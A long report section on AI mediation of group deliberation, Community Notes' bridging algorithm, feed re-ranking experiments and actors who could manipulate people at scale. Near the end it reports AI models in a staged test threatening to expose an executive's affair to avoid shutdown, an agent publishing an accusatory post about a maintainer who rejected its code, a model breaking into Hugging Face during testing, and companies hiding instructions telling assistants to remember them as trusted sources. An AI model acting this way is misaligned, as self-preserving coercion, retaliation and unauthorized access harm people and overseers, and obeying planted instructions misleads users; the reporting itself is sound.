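### Where opinions moved

The criticism round improved the statements. In the three main experiments, with 1,692 people, participants preferred the revised statement to the original about two-thirds of the time. They might have preferred it only because they had worked on it, so the researchers ran another test in which some revisions ignored the criticisms. People ranked the revisions that used the criticisms above those that ignored them.

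Groups also became less divided. Tessler and colleagues scored each group by subtracting the percentage of people on the smaller side from the percentage on the larger. A group of five that splits four to one scores 60 points (80 − 20), and a unanimous group scores 100. Scores rose by about eight points on average. In a group of five, one person switching to the larger side adds 40 points, so the average rise is equivalent to about one person switching in every five discussions. In one of the experiments, the share of unanimous groups rose from 23% to 39%.

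When 372 people read and rated each other's opinions without a mediator, their groups stayed as divided as before. But views also converged when participants preferred a human mediator's statement to the machine's, so mediation itself may have caused the change, whether the mediator was a human or a machine. The researchers measured opinions immediately after the discussions, and the change may fade, as the effects of persuasive conversations do.

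Minority opinions gained weight in the revised statements, but groups moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority. Minorities made up 29% of divided groups on average. According to the researchers' analysis of the text, their opinions had 29% of the weight in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of discussions, and the minority in 20% to 26%. People may have moved towards the majority because its arguments were better or because they noticed they were outnumbered. Participants almost never reported unwanted pressure, according to the 2026 paper by Tessler and colleagues.

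The researchers also held an online citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to reflect the British population. In three weekly sessions, small groups discussed the same nine questions. Support rose from 60% to 75% for reducing the number of people in prison and from 39% to 51% for easier entry for asylum seekers, but views on Brexit did not change.

A slanted mediator could also move many groups in the same direction. Tessler and colleagues checked whether groups moved further when more of the machine's statements leaned one way. They found no reliable link, but their estimate was too imprecise to rule out a modest one.

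### Finding common ground by voting

Polis can handle thousands of people because nobody has to write or negotiate a joint text. Participants vote on one another's short statements. The software groups people who vote alike, then looks for statements that have broad support in every group.

Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, give the score that Polis uses for two groups, which multiplies their rates of agreement. Suppose 300 people in a town vote like the cyclist and 100 vote like the shopkeeper:

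| Statement | Agreement, cyclist's group | Agreement, shopkeeper's group | Agreement overall | Polis score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close the street all week | 90% | 20% | 73% | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 |
| Close it on Saturdays | 65% | 60% | 64% | 0.65 × 0.6 = 0.39 |

Closing the street all week wins on a simple count, but Polis ranks closing it on Saturdays higher because most people in both groups accept it. Polis can find compromises only among the statements people submit, so somebody has to suggest the Saturday closing first.

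In early 2025, Bowling Green, Kentucky, and the surrounding Warren County used Polis to ask residents what the area should be like in 2050. Over 33 days, 7,890 people cast 1,034,868 votes, according to the results site *We Asked. You answered*. That is an average of about 131 votes each. Doug Gorman, who heads the county government, told PBS that an ordinary town hall meeting draws 23 people and that 20 of them are unhappy.

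PBS put participation at about 10% of the city's residents, though it was only about 5% of the county's. Participants also chose to take part, so they may not represent the residents who didn't.

Warren County's *BG2050 Strategic Plan* (2026) describes how Jigsaw, a Google unit, then used an AI tool called Sensemaker to condense about 4,000 ideas into a report on 12 topics. Eight groups of volunteers studied the results, added their own ideas and wrote recommendations, which organizers combined into nine priorities. They presented the plan to the county's governing body in April 2026.

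One of the nine priorities includes developing the riverfront, an idea that got more than 80% positive feedback, Gorman told the Bowling Green Daily News in *What Could BG Be?*. The people writing the plan therefore saw the votes, but the county might have wanted a better riverfront anyway. The plan makes recommendations. Residents could support parks, schools and public transport without choosing between them or agreeing on who would pay.

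The summary itself also has influence. Reboot Democracy's *Democracy's Compression Problem* warns that condensing public comments determines what officials see and what is left out. It argues that people should be able to contest a summary and trace it back to what participants said.

The effect on law was clearer in Taiwan, where a Polis discussion about ride-hailing apps such as Uber contributed to later legislation. PBS reports that the pollster Scott Rasmussen has since used the same platform as Bowling Green to hold a discussion of the United States' future among about 2,500 people, with every congressional district represented. No single authority can act on the results of such a broad discussion.

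Most governments that use AI in public consultation use it for simpler tasks than mediation. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Artificial intelligence can strengthen citizen participation* (2026) describes a joint study with the OECD that covered 50 cases in 22 countries. The most common uses were analysing comments, answering questions and translating.

### Is an endorsed statement an agreement?

The shopkeepers and cyclists might all endorse a sentence about making the street safe and good for business, then resume their argument the next day. People in the Habermas Machine experiments did not have to live with the results, so their endorsements are weak evidence that the machine can settle a real conflict. Walmart's chatbot negotiated deals that suppliers accepted, but those deals were about money and involved only two parties.

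A philosophical objection is that a system built to maximize agreement has the wrong goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports the critic Volpe's argument that Habermas himself did not want deliberation organized around consensus.

In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues reply that common ground need not mean full agreement. A useful statement might record that the group agrees on safer crossings but disagrees about parking, so that a later vote or negotiation can focus on parking. They see the machine's statements as proposals that people can revise or reject. This defence is reasonable, but they accept that somebody still has to settle the parking dispute.

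Vague wording is another worry, because people can endorse the same sentence while expecting different things from it. Dong and colleagues tested this by measuring how much readers disagree about what a statement allows. If a share x of them think it allows a particular case, the score for that case is

disagreement = 4 × x × (1 − x).

Suppose a statement would close the street "when it is busy", and readers judge whether this would let a delivery van enter on a Tuesday afternoon. If half think it would, the score is 1, the maximum. If 90% think so, the score is 0.36. The statement's ambiguity is its average score over many cases.

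Language models invented the cases and simulated the readers. In four Polis discussions, one from Taiwan and three from Austria, more ambiguous statements did not win broader support across groups. When the Habermas Machine's statements were more ambiguous, fewer people agreed strongly and more agreed slightly or stayed neutral. The share who disagreed barely changed, so ambiguity seems to have weakened support without winning over opponents.

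This is useful but not conclusive evidence against the objection. In the only test that compared simulated readers with real ones, which covered 20 university speech policies, the correlation between their scores was only 0.48. The study also did not experimentally vary the wording of any statement. Larger groups may be different, and Tessler and colleagues concede that seeking the approval of thousands of people could produce short, bland statements.

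### Power outside the discussion

The AI mediator counts each resident's ranking equally in its election, which is an improvement on a town meeting where four people do most of the talking. But if one of the five residents owns half the shops on the street and can take the council to court, an agreement she rejects may not last, even if the other four strongly support it.

The election also leaves out what each person could get without a deal. A shopkeeper may prefer weekend closing to all-week closing and still want to block both. Rankings show which statement is most popular, but not whether everyone prefers it to no agreement. Participants rate how strongly they agree with each statement, but the election uses only the predicted rankings.

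People with something to gain may also misstate their views. A shopkeeper who could accept closing the street at weekends might write that any closure would ruin her, hoping to pull the statement towards her side. The 2026 paper acknowledges that the system assumes participants are sincere, and calls for research on strategic behaviour. It suggests that AI could draft early text for negotiations, with established methods used for the details of high-stakes agreements.

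The designers also have power, since they choose the goal, the training data and the voting rule. Tessler and colleagues would let participants see and correct the model's predictions about them, which would expose some errors but not give them control over the design. *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation* (Oleart and Palomo Hernández, 2025) argues more generally against treating AI as the cure for the problems of deliberation.

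Some people will not want to take part if an AI mediates. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) cites a study of 1,850 people in Germany who were less willing to join a deliberation if AI facilitated it. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch call this reluctance an "AI penalty" in *Artificial Intelligence in deliberation* (2025). The participants had not seen what an AI mediator produces, so seeing it might change their minds.

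### Sending an AI instead

The Habermas Machine writes a statement in seconds, but participants need about 15 minutes for each question. If 1,000 residents took part, they would spend a combined 250 hours on a single question. Tessler and colleagues suggest dividing them into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then combining the results in two more stages. This would make the summaries easier to check but would not save the residents any time.

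In *HABERMOLT*, Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) propose letting AI representatives deliberate for people, and they have built a public website to try it. An AI agent interviews a user and keeps notes on the user's views. It periodically looks for discussions and joins those for which it judges that it has enough information. It writes an opinion on the user's behalf, may propose a statement for the group, and ranks the statements other agents have proposed. The Schulze method then uses the agents' rankings to choose the winning statement. Users can change anything their agent has written.

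By May 2026 the site had 159 agents, which had contributed 2,404 opinions to 140 deliberations. Opinions that agents wrote by themselves were more alike (average similarity 0.745, where 1 is the maximum) than those written after an interview about the topic (0.649). In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. Agents with longer notes on their users did not write more distinctive opinions.

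Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, so the comparison is rough. But if the agents express the language model's usual view instead of their users' views, they will agree easily, and their agreement will be weak evidence of what the users would accept.

Of the 91 people whose agents had submitted an opinion on the site, only eight had ever revised one. Some of the others may have been satisfied with what their agents submitted, but many probably never looked at it. Low and colleagues warn that such systems could distort a collective decision while giving the appearance of broad participation.

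They also found that statements which represented the agents well tended to be too general to act on. Two AI judges gave the site's winning statements average scores of 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for being specific enough to use as policy. When the researchers told a single language model to read the opinions and write something specific, the scores rose to 3.9 and 2.9. The judges disagreed about how well these statements represented the agents. One rated them above a standard summary in 26% of comparisons, and the other did so in 87%.

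Deliberation can also change the people who take part, as it did in the Habermas Machine experiments, and users who don't take part miss most of that effect. *Agora* (Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues, 2026) uses AI predictions to let people practice finding agreement themselves. A user drafts a policy, sees how much support a model predicts among 90 people who have given interviews, and revises the draft to win more. In an experiment with 44 students, those who could also hear the interviewees explain their views reported understanding other perspectives better than those who saw only the predicted support. Their drafts also acknowledged more points of view. The predictions matched the interviewees' stated positions 82% of the time, so the interviewees could still reject a policy that the model predicted they would support.

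## Can notes and feeds be ranked for agreement instead of engagement?

A bridging algorithm ranks content higher when people who usually disagree with each other approve of it. It can work from quick ratings, so people don't have to set aside time for a discussion as they do with an AI mediator. Polis uses the idea in public consultations. Community Notes, the largest system built on it, corrects misleading posts on X.

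On X, volunteers write short notes that correct a post or add context, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. If a note scores well enough, everyone sees it under the post. Until the end of February 2022, at least 84% of a note's ratings had to be positive. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) explains that volunteers tended to approve notes from their own political side and reject notes from the other, so the side with more raters could win. X, still called Twitter at the time, then switched to a bridging algorithm.

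### How the formula separates help from loyalty

The algorithm counts helpful as 1, somewhat helpful as 0.5 and not helpful as 0, and predicts each rating as

rating = general average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint).

The algorithm predicts each rating from the note's helpfulness, the rater's leniency, since lenient raters approve of most notes, and a viewpoint score for each of them. It chooses the values that best reproduce all the ratings at once. Without any data on who is left-wing or right-wing, it gives two raters similar viewpoint scores if they have judged the same notes alike, and opposite scores if they keep disagreeing. The rater's and note's viewpoint scores are multiplied together, which raises the predicted rating when their signs match and lowers it when they differ. Support that a note owes to shared politics is captured by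 this product, so it doesn't count towards the helpfulness of at least 0.40 that a note needs for X to display it.

Suppose a post claims that a town is about to ban cars. One volunteer writes a note calling the post propaganda from the motoring lobby. Another writes a note linking to the council's plan, which covers a single street. Ten people rate each note. Raters who usually vote like the cyclist have a viewpoint of +1, and those who usually vote like the shopkeeper have −1. The general average is 0.3, and no rater is unusually lenient or strict.

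| Note | Cyclist's side | Shopkeeper's side | Average rating | Helpfulness | Note's viewpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Propaganda" | 9 helpful | 1 not helpful | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Link to the plan | 3 helpful, 2 somewhat | 3 helpful, 2 somewhat | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 |

For the propaganda note, the formula has to produce a 1 on the cyclist's side and a 0 on the shopkeeper's:

0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1

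0.3 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.

Its helpfulness score is only 0.2, so X would not display it, even though nine out of ten raters called it helpful and it would have passed under the old rule. The note linking to the plan gets a lower rating, 0.8, from both sides. Because viewpoint explains none of that rating, the note's helpfulness score is 0.5, and X would display it.

If the shopkeeper's side had not rated the propaganda note, the ratings alone could not show whether people liked it because it was helpful or because it took their side. The algorithm penalizes large values five times more heavily for helpfulness than for viewpoint, so in such cases it attributes as much of the approval as it can to viewpoint. With ten helpful ratings from the cyclist's side and no ratings from the shopkeeper's, the note's helpfulness score would be about 0.12.

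*Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) traces the formula to matrix factorization, a standard way for recommender systems to predict which items a user will like. A recommender uses the viewpoint product to find items close to the user's own position. Community Notes estimates the same product but leaves it out of the score. The two kinds of system need similar data and code, and differ mainly in what their operators choose to reward.

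### Accurate notes that arrive late or never

Notes reduce the spread of misleading posts when they appear. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), written by people who run the system for X, cites independent research on its effects. In one study, reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared. In another, notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by an average of 62%. In a sample of notes about COVID-19 vaccines, 97% were entirely accurate.

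But a displayed note appears on average 26 hours after the post, according to research cited by Bertani and colleagues, and the half-life of reposts on X is about six hours. If reposts keep halving every six hours, 95% of them happen before the average note appears. A note that cuts the remaining reposts by 46% would then prevent only about 2% of the post's total, compared with 23% if it appeared after six hours. Some notes appear much sooner than average, so the actual benefit varies a lot from post to post.

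Most notes are never shown, and only about 13% of posts with a proposed note display one. Andreou and Sirivianos found that X displayed 27% of notes about scams but only 7% of those about immigration or elections. Stewart, Greenwold and Marselo (2025), in *Community Notes*, cite a report on election misinformation in which 74% of accurate notes did not get enough agreement. The agreement requirement blocks accurate notes that favor one side along with partisan ones, so the system is weakest on the subjects where people most need shared facts.

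The algorithm also oversimplifies disagreement by placing everyone on a single line, which corresponds roughly to left and right. Andreou and Sirivianos refitted the model to 213 million ratings and found that adding a second line improved its predictions. They interpret this line as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets. Among notes that had at least 100 ratings and barely divided left from right, X had displayed 71.5% of those that were least divisive on the second line and 11.7% of those that were most divisive. Some of the rejected notes may have been worse. It isn't obvious what X should do about the others, because requiring agreement along both lines would block even more notes.

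Some languages have too few raters. X displays 7.8% of Greek-language notes, compared with 10.9% of all notes, but the gap disappears after adjusting for how few ratings Greek notes receive.

### A few very busy raters

Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes*, found that about 20% of raters supply 80% of the ratings, and that the most active raters are also the most politically polarized. When they reran X's published code without the ten most active of roughly 1.3 million raters, they found that 4,587 of the 152,565 displayed notes (3%) would no longer be displayed.

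That is a lot of influence for ten people, though it doesn't mean they abused it. The simulation also reopened old notes, whereas X normally locks a note's status after two weeks.

Organized groups are a bigger worry. Nudo et al. and Andreou and Sirivianos both cite a simulation in which small coordinated groups could keep helpful notes from appearing. This is easy when ratings are scarce. In the example above, if two of the ten people who rated the link to the council's plan switched from helpful to not helpful, its helpfulness would fall from 0.5 to 0.3 and it would stay hidden. Getting a misleading note displayed should be harder, because the group would need members whose past ratings put them on opposite sides.

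### Did the new rule change the raters?

A bridging rule might also change how people behave, since volunteers who want a note to appear now have a reason to write for both sides. Bertani and colleagues looked for this by comparing the eight months before the switch with the seven months after, with about 2,200 raters in each period.

Raters criticized one another more but became less clearly divided into two camps. The network of who approved of whose notes fell from 0.74 to 0.65 on a scale where 1 means a perfect split into opposing groups, while the share of negative relationships rose from 32% to 39%. The researchers suggest that this may be partly because new volunteers must build a good rating record before they can write notes, and spotting an obvious flaw is less work than checking a note's sources. Outside evaluators liked the later notes somewhat better, but that difference could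 be due to chance.

X announced the switch together with an expansion of the programme, and the number of people submitting ratings doubled between the two periods. The change also appeared among people who rated notes in both periods, so newcomers can't account for all of it. But Russia invaded Ukraine four days before the switch, and Andreou and Sirivianos found that notes about Ukraine divide raters along the second line as well as the first. A large number of notes on such a subject could have made the two camps less distinct even under the old rule. Bertani and colleagues did not compare topics, and they say their study can't establish cause.

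### AI writes, people rate

Since September 2025, X has let AI systems propose notes, while human raters still decide which ones appear. A year later, the number of notes displayed each day had risen by 86%. In June 2026, X's own AI writer produced 41% of proposed notes and 52% of those displayed. It mostly added to the notes people were writing. Among posts with a displayed note, 42% had no proposal from a human, and 30% had none from an AI.

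According to Miller and colleagues, the writer collects posts that users have questioned and predicts which could receive a helpful note. Two versions of the language model Grok research each post and draft notes, and other models reject weak drafts. After submitting a note, the writer checks its ratings every minute and withdraws it if it looks likely to fail.

X trained one of the Grok versions on what raters had found helpful. This resembles AdLlama's training, but the reward is approval across political lines instead of clicks. The model could go wrong in a similar way, by learning to sound acceptable to both sides instead of being right. One of the models that reject notes checks a note's sources against pictures in the post, which should help, but Miller and colleagues judged the notes by their ratings and did not independently test their accuracy.

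Notes are now easy to draft, but there are too few people to rate them. A note effectively needs ten ratings before it can appear, and 54% of undecided notes have fewer. X therefore limits how many notes each AI writer can submit, based on the writer's score. The score is the number of helpful notes minus the number of unhelpful ones, divided by the total. A writer that scores 10% may submit 50 notes a day, and one that scores 20% may submit 500.

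X's collaborative notes, launched in February 2026, also ran short of raters. Grok drafts a note, raters suggest changes and Grok revises it. De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, studied all 19,146 versions from the first three months. The revisions made notes more helpful on average, but only 1.8% reached helpful status, compared with 14.1% of notes written by AI alone and 9.0% of those written by people alone. The median collaborative note had five raters, compared with 23 for the median human one, and most people who rated a first version did not return to rate the second. The posts may also have been harder to write notes for, since three-quarters of them had attracted no other notes.

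This is the closest Community Notes comes to mediation, because participants can change the text as well as vote on it. As with the Habermas Machine, the drafts improve when people criticize them, but the Habermas Machine's participants were paid to stay until the end.

### Five rankings for six months

Unlike Community Notes, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge changed the order of the feed. This experiment by Stray and colleagues, which slightly reduced polarization, ran from September 2024 to February 2025, around the US presidential election. It included 9,386 people who used Facebook, Reddit or X on a computer.

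Participants installed a browser extension. When they opened a feed, the extension sent the first few dozen posts to the researchers' server, which could reorder, remove or add posts before the page appeared. The control group's posts also went through the server but came back in their original order, so all participants had the same delay. Three of the five new rankings had won a competition judged by academics. The organizers chose the other two, which rely on software from Google's Jigsaw unit.

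| Ranking | What it did | Change in affective polarization (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as curiosity and compassion | No reliable change |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also moved down insults, moral outrage and the like | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with surprising ones, such as a conservative backing a Democrat | No reliable change |
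| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones likely to interest both parties' supporters | No reliable change |
| Add News | Added posts from 95 reliable news outlets | −0.044 |

All five estimates pointed towards less polarization, and together they gave an average fall of about 0.03 standard deviations. The fall came partly from people warming to the other side and partly from their cooling towards their own. General trust in other people rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale.

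The rankings had no detectable effect on most other outcomes, including well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy with the other side, and support for political violence. People reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, mainly in the groups that received extra news or posts that challenged stereotypes. Only 3,739 people completed the final survey, but dropout rates were similar in every group, so dropout probably didn't distort the comparison.

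Diverse Approval is the ranking most like Community Notes. A language model scored each post from 1 to 5 for how valuable, interesting and engaging an average Republican would find it, and did the same for an average Democrat. Only the lower score counted, so a high score for one party could not make up for a low score for the other. The ranking had no reliable effect on polarization. But this is a weak test of the bridging idea, because the ranking relied on a model's estimates of approval, which the researchers did not systematically check, whereas Community Notes uses real ratings.

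Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if a platform adopted such a ranking for everyone. The extension could not change feeds on phones, where people do most of their scrolling, and it gave politicians and journalists no reason to write differently. Their expectation is plausible, but only a platform could test it.

### One hostile post in ten

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports an earlier, shorter experiment that targeted hostility directly. In the summer of 2024, the researchers used a similar extension to re-rank the X feeds of 1,256 Americans. A language model checked political posts for eight attitudes, including partisan animosity, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. Posts that expressed at least four of them made up about a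 tenth of what participants saw.

After three days of ordinary use, the extension pushed these posts far down some people's feeds for a week, which cut the number they saw by 91%. In a parallel experiment, other people got about 11 extra hostile posts a day. People who saw fewer ended up 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale, and people who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder, each compared with a control group. Both estimates are imprecise (the first could be anywhere from 0.2 to 4.1), but opposite changes to the feed had opposite effects, which is reassuring. About three-quarters of participants noticed no change in their experience, so few could have been tailoring their answers to what they thought the researchers wanted. The published version, *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, reports no detectable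 difference between the parties.

Hiding the hostile posts also made people less angry and sad while they scrolled, by 4 to 5 points out of 100, but they reported no difference in the survey afterwards.

Stray and colleagues describe their own result, a 1.5-degree fall, as similar, but the two figures measure different things. Theirs is the fall in the gap between people's feelings towards the two parties, which includes cooling towards their own, while the 2.1 degrees is entirely increased warmth towards the other party. One week of hiding nearly all the hostile posts therefore seems to have done at least as much as months of gentler changes. The rankings differed too much to show whether the effect fades, but nothing here suggests that it builds up over time.

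### Can bridging pay its way?

Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in how long people spent on X or how often they liked and reposted. The larger experiment could detect smaller differences. Its new rankings increased time spent by 0.32 minutes a day on X and reduced it by 0.37 on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit. Stray and colleagues conclude that economic trade-offs do not rule out healthier algorithms.

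That looks right for X. Participants in the shorter experiment spent an average of 44 minutes a day there, so 0.32 minutes would be a gain of about 0.7%. The existing feed evidently didn't hold attention as well as it could have, and X could have slightly increased the time people spent there while also reducing hostility a little.

Facebook is less promising. If someone spends half an hour a day there, losing 0.37 minutes is a fall of 1.2%. Changes this small matter to platforms. Douyin's engineers reported gains in ad revenue of about 0.6% as a success, so a change that lowered revenue by 1% would normally fail an A/B test. Time is also only a rough guide to revenue. The extension left ads where they were, and the researchers did not report its effect on ad income. A calmer feed might be worth either more or less to advertisers.

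The test depended on outside funding from foundations, donors and Jigsaw. Recruiting participants cost more than $400,000, which is about what Meta earns from ads in a minute.

Bridging has done better commercially as a way of moderating content. Meta, TikTok and YouTube have all adopted systems modelled on Community Notes, and Meta dropped its professional fact-checkers in the United States when it introduced its version. Volunteers work for free, and a company that leaves the verdict to them is less exposed to accusations of bias. Neither benefit depends on keeping people scrolling. According to a leaked document cited by Stray and colleagues, Meta has also used approval from diverse groups as a signal for ranking comments, so bridging can be used within a product that otherwise relies on engagement.

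Volunteers who write notes rely partly on the work of paid fact-checkers. Stewart and colleagues cite a report that 12% of notes citing a professional fact-check were published, compared with 8.3% of all notes. Meta was one of the two largest sources of income for fact-checking organizations in 2024. It may end its fact-checking contracts worldwide. If it does, volunteers could lose some of their best sources, especially in languages with only one fact-checking organization.

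### Less hostility is not agreement

Community Notes finds a narrow kind of agreement, in which people who usually disagree endorse the same few sentences about what a post got wrong. That meets the definition of consensus-building, but the rule selects notes that both sides already accept, and it succeeds most often with scams, which hardly anyone defends. The new AI writers go further by drafting text that both sides might approve. Even so, a note can establish that the council's plan covers only one street without helping anyone decide whether to close the street.

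The feed experiments had a different aim, which Stray and colleagues describe as making conflict less destructive, not eliminating it or enforcing consensus. Neither experiment measured as a main outcome whether people's policy views moved closer together. Empathy with the other side, which might make compromise easier, did not change.

Lower hostility could still help indirectly if people who dislike each other less are more willing to negotiate, but the evidence for such benefits is thin. Stray and colleagues acknowledge that some political scientists find only a limited link between affective polarization and support for undemocratic norms or political violence. Their own experiment is consistent with that finding, since polarization fell slightly while support for violence did not change.

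## Who could use this capability to manipulate, and what limits them?

To manipulate people on a large scale, someone needs a way to reach them, information about who is susceptible, messages that work, and enough trust that people listen. Few organizations have all of these, but many can buy what they lack from companies that sell advertising.

| User | Already has | Must buy, borrow or steal |
|---|---|---|
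| Platform | Reach and personal data | Persuasive force, unless it also runs a chatbot |
| Advertiser | Money and customer records | Reach and targeting from platforms, trust from influencers or assistants |
| Political campaign | Voter records and its supporters' trust | Reach, and everyone else's trust |
| Foreign state | Money and staff | Reach and trust, usually through a false identity |
| Fraudster | Very little | Almost everything |
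| AI system with aims of its own | Persuasive force and its users' trust | Reach beyond its own conversations |

A company that runs a popular assistant and also sells ads comes closest to having everything needed to manipulate people, so it matters a great deal whether the company keeps the assistant separate from its ad business.

### Platforms and advertisers

A platform that controls the page can steer people without AI and without convincing them of anything. In September 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion, without admitting wrongdoing, to settle a case with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency. The FTC had accused Amazon of signing people up for Prime, its subscription service, without their clear consent, and of deliberately making it hard to cancel. The alleged methods were confusing buttons and a long series of cancellation pages.

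Advertisers don't control the page, so they pay companies that do to predict who will respond and to reach them. *The Persuasion Pipeline* (Kopp, 2026) reports that marketers increasingly give a platform one goal, such as a sale, and let it decide who sees the ad and how often. An advertiser can therefore reach mostly teenagers without asking for them, and the platform doesn't have to know anyone's age. Kopp, who works for the Center for Digital Democracy, an advocacy group, argues that these systems pick out the people who are easiest to persuade. They also pick out people who would have bought anyway, but a manipulator looking for gamblers or lonely people may only need the system to predict who they are.

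Some companies have tried to exploit people's trust in assistants without paying for it. In February 2026, Microsoft's security researchers reported that 31 companies had hidden instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on web pages. Clicking a button sent the reader's assistant a request for a summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. The researchers counted attempts, so their figure doesn't show how often the instructions changed a recommendation.

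### Campaigns and states

Political campaigns have detailed voter records and loyal supporters, but they have to pay to reach most other people. AI has made their material cheaper to produce. In October 2025 the Senate Republicans' campaign committee released a video of an AI-generated Chuck Schumer, the Senate's Democratic leader, saying a sentence that the real Schumer had given to a news site. The video carried a small AI label, but viewers could still falsely remember seeing him say it.

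Lack of trust is the main limit on foreign states, since few voters in Bolivia would knowingly take political advice from Russian operatives. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, describes a fake research organization that Russian operatives appeared to control. People it recruited in Latin America wrote much of what it published, apparently without knowing whom they were working for. The operatives used ChatGPT to forge leaked documents and write scripts for audio recordings. Some of the false claims spread far enough to prompt official denials. *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that OpenAI rated the operation Category 5 on a six-step scale of how far such campaigns spread, and that it was the first OpenAI had disrupted at that level.

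The Iranian operation depended on editors for its reach. Its operators invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen publications, one of which had almost 2 million Facebook followers. They also generated batches of social media comments, which got few likes, views or replies.

Another Russian campaign promoted a supposed expert community, the International Burke Institute, whose website listed famous scholars. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reports that 34 of the 36 articles investigators checked were copied from elsewhere. One article on migration appeared under the name of an Australian professor of food science. The institute's posts typically got few views, but OpenAI was more concerned that the operators could expand what they had built.

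States can also hire contractors to do this. OpenAI's *Operation "Stop News"* (2025) describes a Russian operation aimed at Africa and Britain that looked like the work of a marketing company.

### A scam with a sales department

Criminals have already combined targeted ads with a chatbot that talks to the people who click on them. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a romance scam against Indonesian men that very likely operated from Cambodia.

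The scammers used ChatGPT to write ads for a fake dating service and paid a social network to show them to men interested in "golf", "yachts" and "fine dining". The ads led to a chatbot that posed as a flirtatious receptionist, asked what kind of woman the man preferred, and sent him to the messaging app Telegram. The link contained a tracking address and a promotional code, which online shops use to trace customers to the ads that brought them in. On Telegram, human operators and automated messages built his trust, and then a "mentor" pressed him to pay for increasingly expensive "tasks".

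The scam operation had departments called Lead Generation and Reception Team, and it estimated in daily reports how much each victim could still pay. OpenAI thinks it probably defrauded hundreds of people a month, but the evidence comes mostly from the scammers' own messages.

A scam like this can make money even if its ads hardly work. One letter demanded 20.5 million rupiah, or about $1,200 (OpenAI's report gives $12,000, apparently because of a misplaced decimal point). Suppose the ads cost $25 per thousand showings, roughly the price of American political ads in 2020:

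cost of a million showings = 1,000 × $25 = $25,000

payments needed to cover it = $25,000 ÷ $1,200 ≈ 21.

The scammers would need one payment for every 48,000 showings to cover the cost of the ads. The typical Facebook campaign gained about one extra buyer for every 20,000 showings, so the scam's ads could be less than half as effective and still break even. Staff would cost extra, but ads in Indonesia are probably cheaper.

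A platform's ad system can make fraud easier by learning who is likely to respond, so a fraudster doesn't need a list of gullible people. Reuters reported in November 2025 that Meta had projected internally that 10% of its 2024 revenue, about $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. Meta said the estimate was rough and included too much. People who clicked on scam ads were likely to see more of them, because the system treated clicks as a sign of interest. According to the documents Reuters obtained, Meta banned an advertiser only when its software estimated at least a 95% chance of fraud, and charged other suspected scammers higher prices.

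### AI systems with aims of their own

Most of the evidence that an AI system might manipulate people for its own purposes comes from staged tests. In 2025 Anthropic had 16 models handle a fictional company's email. In one scenario, the emails revealed that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down. Many of the models threatened to expose the affair, some in more than nine runs out of ten. This is coercion in Carroll and colleagues' terms, because the executive would know what was being done to him. The researchers had designed the scenario to leave the models few other ways to avoid the shutdown.

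A less artificial case occurred in February 2026. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the plotting software Matplotlib, rejected code from an AI agent, and the agent published a blog post accusing him of prejudice. The agent's anonymous owner later said that nobody had told it to write the post, but outsiders can't easily confirm this.

An AI system capable of persuasion would also need money, accounts or stolen access to influence large numbers of people. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, during testing. OpenAI was not monitoring the model because it had underestimated the model's abilities. The break-in had nothing to do with persuasion, but it shows that a model can gain access that nobody gave it.

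### What holds manipulators back

People who want to manipulate others need an audience as well as good messages. In one Russian operation that OpenAI investigated, some AI-written posts got tens of thousands of views, while others from the same batch got almost none. OpenAI concluded that how popular the posting accounts were probably mattered more than the use of AI. It gave a Chinese campaign about technology and tariffs the lowest rating on its scale because the campaign stayed on one platform and showed no sign of spreading further.

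These reports have two weaknesses as evidence. OpenAI has an interest in finding that AI was not the decisive factor, and it can study only the operations it catches, which may exclude the most successful ones.

Access controls stop some requests but not a determined state. A ChatGPT user with links to Chinese law enforcement asked for a plan to discredit Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. The user's later status reports suggested the operation had gone ahead without ChatGPT. The wider effort employed at least hundreds of staff, operated thousands of fake accounts and ran AI models on its own computers, where no foreign company could block their use. Automation might eventually replace many of those staff, which would make such an effort affordable for smaller states.

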